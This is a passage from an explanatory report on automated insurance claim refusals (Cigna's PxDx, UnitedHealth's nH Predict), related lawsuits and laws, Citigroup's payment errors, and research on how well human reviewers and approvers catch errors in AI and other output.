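3. If it does not, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to one of Cigna's doctors in a batch.
4. The doctor signs the whole batch electronically without opening any patient's file.

Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for more than 70 doctors. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the two months. Another told the reporters that signing 50 took ten seconds.

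Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though only a test could have revealed one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

Before PxDx, the cost of checking claims limited how many Cigna refused. Former executives said a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for one nerve test without looking at the file. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a proper review had cost even $200, reviewing those claims would have cost more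 than $3.5 million, more than the estimated saving. Cigna added the test to the list and began refusing claims for it almost automatically.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built PxDx to pay routine claims faster, and that it was wrong to describe PxDx as a way to reject claims without examining them. It also noted that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from getting care. That is a fair point about the immediate harm, but patients still had to pay the bill or fight it. In its formal reply to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the federal law on employee benefits and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

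### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict is a forecasting tool for patients who leave hospital but still need care. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth, which also sells Medicare Advantage plans. These are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long that person will stay in a nursing facility.

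In November 2023 patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to end people's cover. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* by Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now criticises the insurance industry.

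UnitedHealth denies the allegation. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but may not refuse it. If they cannot establish that care is necessary, they pass the case to one of about 122 doctors. The company says the doctor examines the patient's own records and applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

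Paying claims automatically while requiring a person to sign refusals is sensible in principle, because it makes refusing harder than approving. A forecast can still lead to more refusals without deciding any of them. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs facility care. If each review carried a 4% chance of a wrong refusal, a patient with three reviews would face about a 12% chance of at least one, and a patient with six would face about 22%. Limits on the software's autonomy therefore have to cover who chooses the review dates as well as who signs the refusal.

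Staff targets could have a similar effect. Potter cites earlier press reports that in 2023 naviHealth aimed to keep stays within 1% of the tool's forecasts, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If those reports are right, a coordinator had a reason to refer a patient to a doctor on the forecast date even if the patient plainly needed longer.

### What the Senate found about refusal rates

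*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, examined the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers: UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. UnitedHealth and CVS refused requests for care after a hospital stay about three times as often as requests in general, and Humana refused them more than 16 times as often.

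These findings come from the companies' own records and are much stronger evidence than an allegation in a lawsuit. They still do not show that nH Predict caused the increase, because naviHealth took over the reviews for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, bringing new staff, procedures and targets along with the tool. The figures also concern requests to start care, whereas the named plaintiffs' cases are about care that UnitedHealth stopped paying for. UnitedHealth says that its doctors never relied on the tool to refuse requests to start care and that coordinators stopped using it for those requests in May 2023.

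A refusal rate can rise because an insurer wrongly refuses more claims, or because it tightens its checks and stops paying for unnecessary stays. A doctor would have to re-examine the refused cases to tell which had happened.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Neither case has reached trial. In the Cigna case, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) narrowed the claims. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that all six plaintiffs had failed to state a claim for the benefits themselves, although the judge let them try again. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that some could continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and competed unfairly. A ruling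 like this decides only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law.

In August 2026, the two sides agreed to drop another plaintiff from the case (*Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas*, 2026). Twelve days later, Cigna and the two remaining plaintiffs asked for more time (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). The court had not yet decided whether those two could represent Cigna's other customers.

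The UnitedHealth case has narrowed, which limits what we can learn from it. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's plan documents, in which the company told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents about nH Predict's purpose, staff incentives and its internal AI review board, but left open whether the tool decides coverage. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent all affected members, and a trial-ready date of early December 2027.

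The plaintiffs could win without anyone establishing how many refusals were medically wrong. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), one measure of their loss is the extra premium that members paid for a promised kind of review. That claim is about who made the decisions. The judge dismissed the claims that would have required the court to determine whether the decisions were right.

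### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The 90% error rate widely attributed to nH Predict is, as Potter explains, the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The figure comes from the complaint, which also puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2%.

Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 requests. If 0.2% of patients appeal and 90% of them win, the insurer reverses 180 refusals. Nobody has re-examined the other 99,800. From the appeals alone, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were right, to 99.98%, if all were wrong.

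The 0.2% may not describe UnitedHealth's patients. Rogin, reporting for PBS News, gives the same share for more than 49 million refusals by health insurers in 2021. Potter's figures for Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole are more useful. These insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that were appealed. That is at least 300,000 reversals, or nearly one in ten of all refusals. Some of the reversed refusals may have been reasonable at the time, because a doctor can win an appeal by sending a record that was missing from the original request.

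People who appeal differ from people who don't, which can bias the figure in either direction. A patient with a strong case and a helpful doctor is more likely to appeal, which makes refusals look worse than they are. But some of the sickest patients also have strong cases and may be too ill to appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal, and one former executive said that many people would simply pay a bill of a few hundred dollars. The lack of an appeal is therefore weak evidence that a refusal was right, as the unappealed fraud findings in Michigan showed.

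To measure the error rate, an insurer or regulator could draw a random sample from all refusals, including those without an appeal, and have independent doctors decide each case without knowing the original decision. A sample of 400 would show how often the doctors disagree with the refusals, to within about five percentage points. This would cost far less than re-examining every refusal and would give a regulator a better estimate of the error rate than appeals could, however many were filed.

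### Laws that require a clinician

Since 2024 Medicare's rules have required private plans to base decisions about whether care is necessary on the patient's history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A doctor or other health professional with relevant expertise must review any refusal made on medical grounds. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, applied these rules to forecasting tools. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not stop paying based on that prediction alone.

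California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so Cigna's objection to the word "algorithm" would matter less under it. Only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional, not software, may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must take account of the individual patient and may not rely only on group data.

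Other states followed. Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, bars automated systems from making any part of a refusal on medical grounds, but insurers may use them for administrative work and fraud detection. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually, using independent judgement. None of these state laws covers everyone, because federal law exempts many large employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance rules.

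| Rule | Decision that needs a clinician | Check on the quality of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | Refusing care as medically unnecessary | Lists what the decision must take into account; CMS can audit individual cases |
| California SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or changing care on medical grounds | Insurers must review the tool's results and regulators can inspect it; no accuracy test for the clinician |
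| Texas SB 815 | Refusing care on medical grounds, with no part of the decision left to software | The regulator can inspect how an insurer uses its tools; no accuracy test for the clinician |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Refusing a claim or a request for care on medical grounds | Requires independent judgement but sets no measure of it |

All four rules rightly restrict automated refusals while leaving insurers free to automate approvals. They do less to ensure that the human review is careful. Cigna's doctors signed the PxDx refusals, so requiring only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing. The duty to consider each patient's circumstances is stronger, and timing records could prove a flagrant breach, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But a minimum review time would prevent little beyond the worst practice, because a doctor who spends three minutes on each case may be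 reading carefully or may simply have learned to wait before clicking.

UnitedHealth says that only doctors refuse care and that they look at individual records, a process that would satisfy much of what these laws require. The dispute is over how much the forecast influenced the doctors and the staff who sent them cases. A regulator could test that by giving two groups of doctors the same files, showing the forecast to only one group, and comparing how often each group refused care.

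### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Original Medicare, which the government runs itself, has traditionally required approval in advance for very few services. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments that CMS considers prone to overuse, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and a type of keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A provider who doesn't ask in advance faces a review before Medicare pays.

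Under WISeR, as under the state laws, software may help approve a request, but a licensed clinician has to make any recommendation against payment. A provider can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary.

The payment terms are less reassuring because CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews prevent, so the company earns more when its clinicians refuse more. CMS also adjusts the payment for performance on quality measures, which could offset the incentive if wrong refusals cost a company enough. If a company keeps 10% of the saving on a $10,000 procedure, it gains $1,000 from a refusal, right or wrong. If CMS found one in every 20 wrong refusals, the penalty for each one it found would have to exceed $20,000 to make wrong refusals unprofitable.

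To show that the pilot works, CMS would need to have independent clinicians check a random sample of final refusals and find out what happened to the patients. Lower spending will not be enough evidence, because wrong refusals reduce spending too. Counting first refusals would not be enough either, since providers can resubmit.

### Why paying and refusing need different settings

An insurer can cap the loss from a wrong payment by limiting how much an agent can pay on a single claim, for example to A$500. It can also spread such losses over all its customers and look for them later in its records. It cannot cap the harm from a wrong refusal in this way. That harm falls on one person, who may not know the refusal was wrong, and a payment two years later cannot replace rehabilitation that would have helped the patient at the time.

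Wrong payments and wrong refusals also justify different amounts of checking. Suppose a person's check of a food claim costs A$20 and the average claim is A$250. Even if the person caught every wrong payment, checking all the claims would pay for itself only if more than 8% were wrong. If the person caught half, more than 16% would have to be wrong. Suppose instead that a doctor's review costs $200 and a wrong refusal leaves a patient with a $10,000 bill. A review that caught every error would be worth its cost if only 2% of refusals were wrong. This calculation includes the patient's loss, which Cigna left out of its estimate for the nerve test. Its staff estimated the company's saving and noted that patients might pay more, but did not estimate how much.

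Wrong payments do harm whoever funds the plan, however. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reports that six employers sued UnitedHealth in October 2026, alleging that it had improperly approved insurance claims. The employers fund their health plans themselves, and UnitedHealth runs them. An administrator that pays with someone else's money has less reason to look for its own mistakes, so those who fund the plan should help set the limit and see the results of the checks.

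A suitable setting for small claims would let an agent pay claims below a limit without human approval and send everything else to a person. It would also have to treat a reduced payment as a partial refusal. If Nemo's payout agent had valued Laura's A$250 of food at A$150, it would have refused A$100 of her claim. Delay can also amount to a refusal if doubtful claims sit in a queue until customers give up. For small claims, the insurer could avoid this by paying automatically if nobody has decided within, say, five days.

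Automatic payment also changes the work of the staff who handle the remaining claims. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are invalid, and an agent pays 800 claims, of which ten are invalid. The staff then get 200 claims, of which 40 are invalid, so the share of invalid claims they see rises from 5% to 20%. They may start to suspect every claim they get, although 160 of the 200 are valid. An insurer could test whether staff refuse valid claims out of habit by mixing in, unmarked, some claims that the agent would have paid.

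### Does automatic payment invite fraud?

Anyone who learns that an insurer pays claims under A$500 without human review can claim A$490 for food they never had. This is a serious objection to automatic payment because fraudsters can repeat a trick that works and share it with others, whereas honest mistakes don't spread that way.

A final human review would not necessarily stop this, because a handler who reads a summary of Laura's claim can't look inside her freezer. The useful evidence comes from other sources, such as the electricity company's record of which streets lost power and a search for other claims from the same bank account. Software can check both faster than a person. Lemonade uses facial recognition to flag claims that one person submits under several names, and sends them to human investigators.

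Random checks catch organised fraud much better than isolated lies. If an insurer investigates 5% of small claims at random and a gang submits 100 false ones, there is a 99.4% chance that the insurer will investigate at least one of them. Someone who lies once has only a 5% chance of being investigated, but the insurer loses at most A$500. A limit on the number of automatic payments per customer would stop that person from repeating the lie indefinitely. A limit on the total paid after each storm would cap the losses from both a gang and a faulty weather check.

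Lemonade's results offer some reassurance, though they don't measure fraud. Lemonade (2026) reports a gross loss ratio of 52%, or 52 cents in claims for every dollar of premium, a record low for the company. Automating more than half of its claims has evidently not caused heavy losses. But higher prices or a mild year for storms could have lowered the ratio enough to hide some fraud. Savings on handling can also pay for some losses. In a passage on pet insurance, Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 25* gives a handling cost of only $14 per claim.

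The objection is stronger for larger claims, and for any claim whose only evidence is a photograph or invoice that AI can fake. Those claims need independent evidence or a person's approval before payment. But even a good fraud check should not refuse claims by itself. When few claims are fraudulent, most of the claims it flags can come from honest customers. An investigator can clear those customers with a phone call or a request for a receipt, whereas automatic refusal would treat every flagged claim as fraud.

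## Human approval of payments: Citigroup's errors

When a payment is too large for an AI agent to make alone, a person usually has to approve it. Banks relied on approval by two or three people long before AI agents existed. Two errors at the American banking group Citigroup, neither involving an AI agent, show how such approval can fail. In 2020 three people approved a payment that sent out almost $900 million by mistake. In 2024 two people missed an entry of $81 trillion that should have been $280.

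### The Revlon payment

Citibank, part of Citigroup, administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money, repaying principal that was not due for another three years.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In Re* (2022) describes how this happened. A few lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a new one. The easiest way to record the exchange in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were paying it off, which triggered the interest payments. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to direct it to a "wash account", an internal account for entries that move no cash.

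By default, Flexcube sent payments out of the bank. The bank's manual told staff to override this by entering the wash account in three of the boxes on the screen, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. The employee who set up the payment used only PRINCIPAL. Park (2022), one of the appeal judges, calls the boxes "cryptically named" in *In re*. Someone who wanted to redirect the principal could easily assume that the box marked PRINCIPAL was enough.

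### Three approvals of one mistake

Citibank's "six-eye" rule required three people to handle such a payment. A "maker" entered it, a "checker" verified it and an "approver" gave final approval. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three wrongly believed that setting PRINCIPAL alone would keep the money in the bank.

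This is in principle a stronger control than having one person prepare a payment and another approve it, but each of the three could see the wash account next to PRINCIPAL and conclude that the entry was right. Their emails reinforced that belief, because the maker told the checker that the principal was going to the wash account, and the checker told the approver the same. Both emails described what the maker intended rather than what Flexcube would do.

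A fourth approver with the same belief would have approved the payment too, so catching the error required different information. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money to cover the interest, so comparing the outgoing payment with the money received would have revealed a gap of almost $900 million. The statements Citibank prepared for the lenders also listed only interest, and the lenders received more than 100 times those amounts. Software could make either comparison without anyone knowing what FRONT and FUND meant. It would have to check the outgoing wires themselves, because the entries in Flexcube were supposed to look like a full repayment.

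### The fight to recover the money

The wires went out at around 6 p.m. Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and began sending recall notices at about 2:25 p.m. Managers who controlled about half the money quickly agreed to return it. The others, who held more than $500 million, refused. Revlon was in serious financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so these lenders had received several times what their loans were worth.

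Citibank sued and lost at trial in 2021. In September 2022 the appeals court overturned that judgment because the lenders had notice of the mistake and Revlon did not yet owe them the principal. By then the disputed money had been frozen for two years. If the debt had already been due, New York law might have let the lenders keep the money.

### $81 trillion instead of $280

The second error began in mid-March 2024, when Citigroup's sanctions screening stopped four payments, worth $280 in total, to a customer's account in Brazil. This was apparently a false alarm, and the bank soon cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in its system. Its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee should have deleted the zeros but didn't.

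A second employee checked the entry but missed the mistake. The bank processed the entry in April, at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after it posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later.

These details come from The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times report based on an internal account and people familiar with the event. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) takes the number of employees involved from the same report, so it does not independently confirm that number. But it includes a statement from Citigroup confirming the error and the reversal.

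Citigroup told Lake that the entry was between two of its own ledger accounts. It could therefore reverse the entry without asking anyone outside the bank to return money. The bank also said that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving, which may be true, but the incident did not test those controls.

A simple limit on the amount field would have caught this error without human judgement, because the amount was more than 500 times Citigroup's market value of about $150 billion. An approver is more useful for payments that are plausible in size but wrong in some other way.

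| | Revlon, 2020 | Customer's account, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended payment | About $7.8 million in interest | $280 |
| Mistaken amount | About $894 million in principal | $81 trillion |
| People who missed it | Three | Two |
| Time until the bank acted or noticed | About 20 hours until the first recall notices | 90 minutes after posting |
| Where the money went | To lenders outside the bank | Between the bank's own ledger accounts |
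| Recovery | About half returned quickly; the rest frozen for two years | Reversed within hours |

The much larger error in 2024 was easier to repair because the money never left the bank. Even if Citibank had noticed the Revlon error after 90 minutes, the wires would already have gone, and it would still have had to ask the lenders for the money. To help with Revlon, the balance check that worked in 2024 would have had to run before the wires left.

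Citigroup had 13 "near misses" of at least $1 billion in 2023 and ten in 2024, according to the internal report that The Irish Times describes. In these incidents, the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the funds. The counts omit errors that approvers stopped in time and losses the bank never recovered, so they can't be used to calculate how often approvers catch errors. To measure that, researchers have to have reviewers check work that contains a known number of errors.

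### What reviewers catch

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to back-office work. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers thought an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted errors of the kinds that language models make. Each worker checked ten figures, and the analysis covers the last seven, of which four were wrong.

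How many errors people caught depended heavily on the type of error:

- They caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as those with two digits swapped.
- They caught about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category.
- They caught only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the task's rules, such as whether a figure covered the whole company.

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but a reviewer had to understand them to see that a figure was wrong. The Revlon error is of this last type, because the entry looked right to anyone who misunderstood the rule for the three boxes. The $81 trillion entry is closer to a misspelt figure. Most people in the experiment caught misspelt figures, so it is more surprising that two bank employees missed this entry.

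Beck and colleagues also tested ways of making people more careful. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, although it was only £0.75. People who had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 68% compared with 66%. An approval screen that requires a written reason for refusals but not for approvals could therefore encourage approvals.

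People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. This fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The result does not prove that trust caused the misses, because the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, and some people may have found the rules hard.

People spent an average of 55 seconds on each figure, whether they judged it correctly or not. Timing records would show refusals made in 1.2 seconds, but they would be a poor measure of the quality of ordinary reviews.

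Specialists miss planted errors too. *EduPanel* (2026) reports that experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. Neither experiment used professional payment approvers, who know their work better but may also have approved thousands of correct payments in a row. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also points out that most controlled studies in this area use artificial checking tasks. Banks therefore have reason to measure their own approvers' performance rather than rely on these percentages.

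### When errors are rare

More than half of the figures in the scored part of Beck and colleagues' experiment were wrong, whereas nearly all the payments that a bank's approver sees are right. Research on medical images suggests that errors are harder to catch when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. The students were not checking AI output. When only 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those pictures on average. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms.

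Part of this shift is reasonable, because a doubtful picture is more likely to be normal when almost all pictures are. But a bank loses far more from a bad payment than from an unnecessary question, so its approvers should stay suspicious even when errors are rare.

Adding reviewers did not help when the group decided by majority vote. When 10% of the pictures showed cancer, the majority vote of seven students missed more cancers than a single student did. Voting amplifies the typical voter's tendency, so it makes results worse when each person is more likely to miss an error than catch it. In payment approval, however, any one approver can usually stop the payment. Under that rule, an extra reviewer can't increase the number of misses if the others stay as careful as before.

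### When AI help improves review

A study of debt claims shows that AI can improve human review. In Los Angeles, companies that buy unpaid debts ask the court to order payment, and most of the people they sue never respond. Court staff spend about four minutes checking more than a dozen legal requirements in each case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 92 requests. The court had granted all of them, including six with defects serious enough to require rejection.

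The researchers then trained 66 law students to review such cases and gave half of them an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and quoted the supporting passage from the files. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than students working alone, and took 26% less time. In 18 reviews, the company had asked for more in its final request than in its original complaint. Students with the assistant caught this 17 times, compared with 11 times for those working alone. The counts are small, but the results show that speed and accuracy can improve together.

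The assistant worked best when the answer was a fact somewhere in many pages, such as the date of the last payment. Checking a quoted date against the file is quicker than searching for it. Deciding whether the company had proved that it owned the debt takes more reasoning, and students caught three of six defects there with or without help. Quotations would not have helped the Revlon approvers much either, because they had the relevant setting in front of them and misunderstood it.

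Worledge and colleagues could measure automation bias because they had a comparison group of students who worked without the assistant. They looked for cases in which students with the assistant accepted a wrong recommendation and students without it answered correctly. They found a few such cases for most requirements, but students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and its correct advice prevented more errors than its wrong advice caused.

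Students using the assistant were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, and slightly less accurate on the seventh. The researchers did not show that these differences were more than chance. Better reasons to keep a person in this process may be to have someone responsible for the decision and to catch the occasional serious mistake that an average conceals.

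Court staff probably missed some of the defects because they have four minutes for each case. But the students also had a checklist of every requirement, so workload can't explain all of the difference between the two groups. A checklist is an easy improvement, and one with separate items for FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL could have exposed the Revlon mistake.

Other ways of presenting AI output have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three user studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Participants missed small errors with large consequences when they read a long list of the agent's steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing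 users how confident the AI was and having it ask them questions each made them more likely to follow good advice than bad.

AI help is least reliable on the cases that an escalation rule is most likely to send to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI model was unsure, 76 of which the model got wrong. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right, but did not improve it significantly where the model was wrong. An approver who gets an escalated payment should therefore look at the invoice and the supplier's record before reading the agent's recommendation.

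### What a second reviewer adds

Firms often respond to missed errors by adding another reviewer. Whether this works depends on which errors the new reviewer catches. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, assumes that human review corrects 80% of the real errors that AI flags. This assumed rate is convenient for estimating how much a second reviewer would help.

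If each of two reviewers catches 80% of errors, the share that gets past both is:

20% × the chance that the second reviewer misses an error the first has missed

If the reviewers are independent, the second misses 20% of the errors the first missed, so only 4% of all errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 20% get past both, the same as with one reviewer. The table shows the cases in between for 10,000 payments, 100 of them wrong, when a second review costs about £1 per payment.

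| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Errors that get past both | Extra errors the second catches | Cost per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 4 | 16 | £625 |
| 40% | 8 | 12 | £833 |
| 60% | 12 | 8 | £1,250 |
| 100% (all blind spots shared) | 20 | 0 | No benefit |

A third reviewer adds even less when some errors are invisible to everyone. Suppose that all the reviewers miss ten of the 100 errors because they misunderstand the same screen, and that each reviewer independently catches 80 of the other 90. One reviewer misses 20 errors, two together miss about 11, and three together miss about ten. The third reviewer catches only about one more error, and adding more reviewers would not catch the last ten. Comparing money in with money out might catch all ten.

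A second reviewer can also make the first less careful. If two reviewers rely on each other and each catches only 55% of errors, together they miss about 20% (assuming their misses are independent), no fewer than one careful person would.

AI reviewers also miss some of the same errors as each other. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. The Revlon mistake was also an omission, since the maker left two boxes unset. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also increase as a firm combined more systems.

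### Testing approvers with planted errors

How often two reviewers agree doesn't show a bank whether they miss the same errors. Suppose each finds 80 errors in the same batch, with 64 in common. A standard estimate of the total multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives 80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100 errors. Together the reviewers have found 96, so about four remain. If both find the same 80 errors, the formula gives a total of 80, and the bank concludes that it has found everything, even though there could be 20 more errors that neither reviewer can see.

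Planted errors avoid this problem because the bank knows how many there are. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding outputs known to be wrong to the approval queue and measuring whether reviewers catch them. It also recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the firm should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. These proposals are untested, but a bank could test the limit by checking whether reviewers catch fewer planted errors on busy days.

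With 50 planted errors and a true catch rate of 80%, the measured rate would usually be within about 11 percentage points of the true one. The types of error planted can matter more than the number. If Beck and colleagues had planted only misspelt figures, they would have measured a catch rate of 82% and would not have learned that people missed most of the errors that depended on understanding the rules.

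Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images for pay or prizes. They mixed in test images and told people whether they had judged those correctly. Throughout the experiment, 20% of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these when half of the test images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. This was probably partly because they became more willing to call any image cancerous, so a bank that plants errors should also count false alarms.

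A bank that plants faulty payments to test its approvers needs a block that stops those payments from leaving, even if everyone approves them. The approvers must neither control nor see this block. With such a block, Citibank could have planted a loan repayment with only PRINCIPAL set to the wash account. All three people would presumably have approved it, and the bank would have discovered their shared mistake without losing any money. The test's designer would have had to work from the manual, because the approvers would have described the wrong setting as correct.

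## Audit firms: tools certified by the firm that uses them

Audit firms now use AI tools in their audits, and each firm decides for itself whether a tool is good enough. But a firm seldom learns what its audits have missed, because a client's accounts look much the same whether the audit found every serious error or overlooked one. A bank, by contrast, can plant faulty payments to find out what its approvers miss.

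### Reasonable assurance

A company's outside auditor gives an opinion on whether its financial statements contain a material misstatement. The auditor offers reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Auditors usually test samples instead of every transaction, and many figures in the accounts are estimates that nobody can prove right or wrong.

Auditors use the term audit risk for the chance of approving accounts that contain a material misstatement. In simplified form:

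audit risk = chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement × chance that the audit misses it

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's accounts contain a material misstatement, and the planned audit would miss it 25% of the time. The audit risk is then 5%. If the auditor relies on a tool with a fault that makes it skip some of the company's contracts, the chance of a miss might rise to 60%. That would raise the audit risk to 12%, but the auditor would still believe it was 5%. In practice auditors mostly rate these risks in words such as "high" and "low", but they can still underestimate the risk in the same way.

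An error by an agent that keeps a company's books can create a misstatement, while an error in the auditor's tool can leave an existing one undetected. At the Philadelphia law firm in the APEX test, two records agreed because both left out the same costs. An auditor whose tool compared them would have missed the error too. The client and the auditor are more likely to miss the same error when they use the same model or make the same comparison.

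### Three risks in the FRC's guidance

The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, published guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026. It was the first such guidance from any audit regulator, according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). The FRC developed it with a working group that included eight audit firms. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* lists current and potential uses of these tools, from translating documents to carrying out certain audit procedures.

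One of the FRC's three categories of risk to audit quality is deficient output, where the tool may invent information, leave something out, distort a meaning, reason badly or contradict itself. Sometimes the instructions are at fault. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's controls one at a time and then combine the results, but not to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so the tool may rate the controls as a whole too highly.

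The risk of misuse is that an auditor misunderstands a correct output. For example, a tool might search a contract for leases and summarise the relevant clauses. An auditor who takes this for a summary of the whole contract may not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

Non-compliant methodology is the risk that a firm's instructions fall short of auditing standards, even if the tool works and the auditor follows the instructions. AI can examine all of a company's sales instead of a sample, but it may establish less about each sale than an auditor would by inspecting the documents. A firm would overstate what it knew if it treated a light check of 100,000 sales as strong evidence about each one. Better models would make deficient output rarer, but they would not stop auditors from misreading summaries or firms from claiming too much for a procedure.

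### Errors that arise between components

An agentic tool usually has several components. For example, one may extract text, another may evaluate it, a third may do the arithmetic, and a language model may decide what happens next. The FRC describes three ways such a combination can fail.

- **Amplification:** a small error grows as later components process it. A tool misreads one invoice in a sample of 50 and reports a £500 difference that doesn't exist. The next component projects the sample's result onto all 10,000 invoices and reports a likely error of £100,000.
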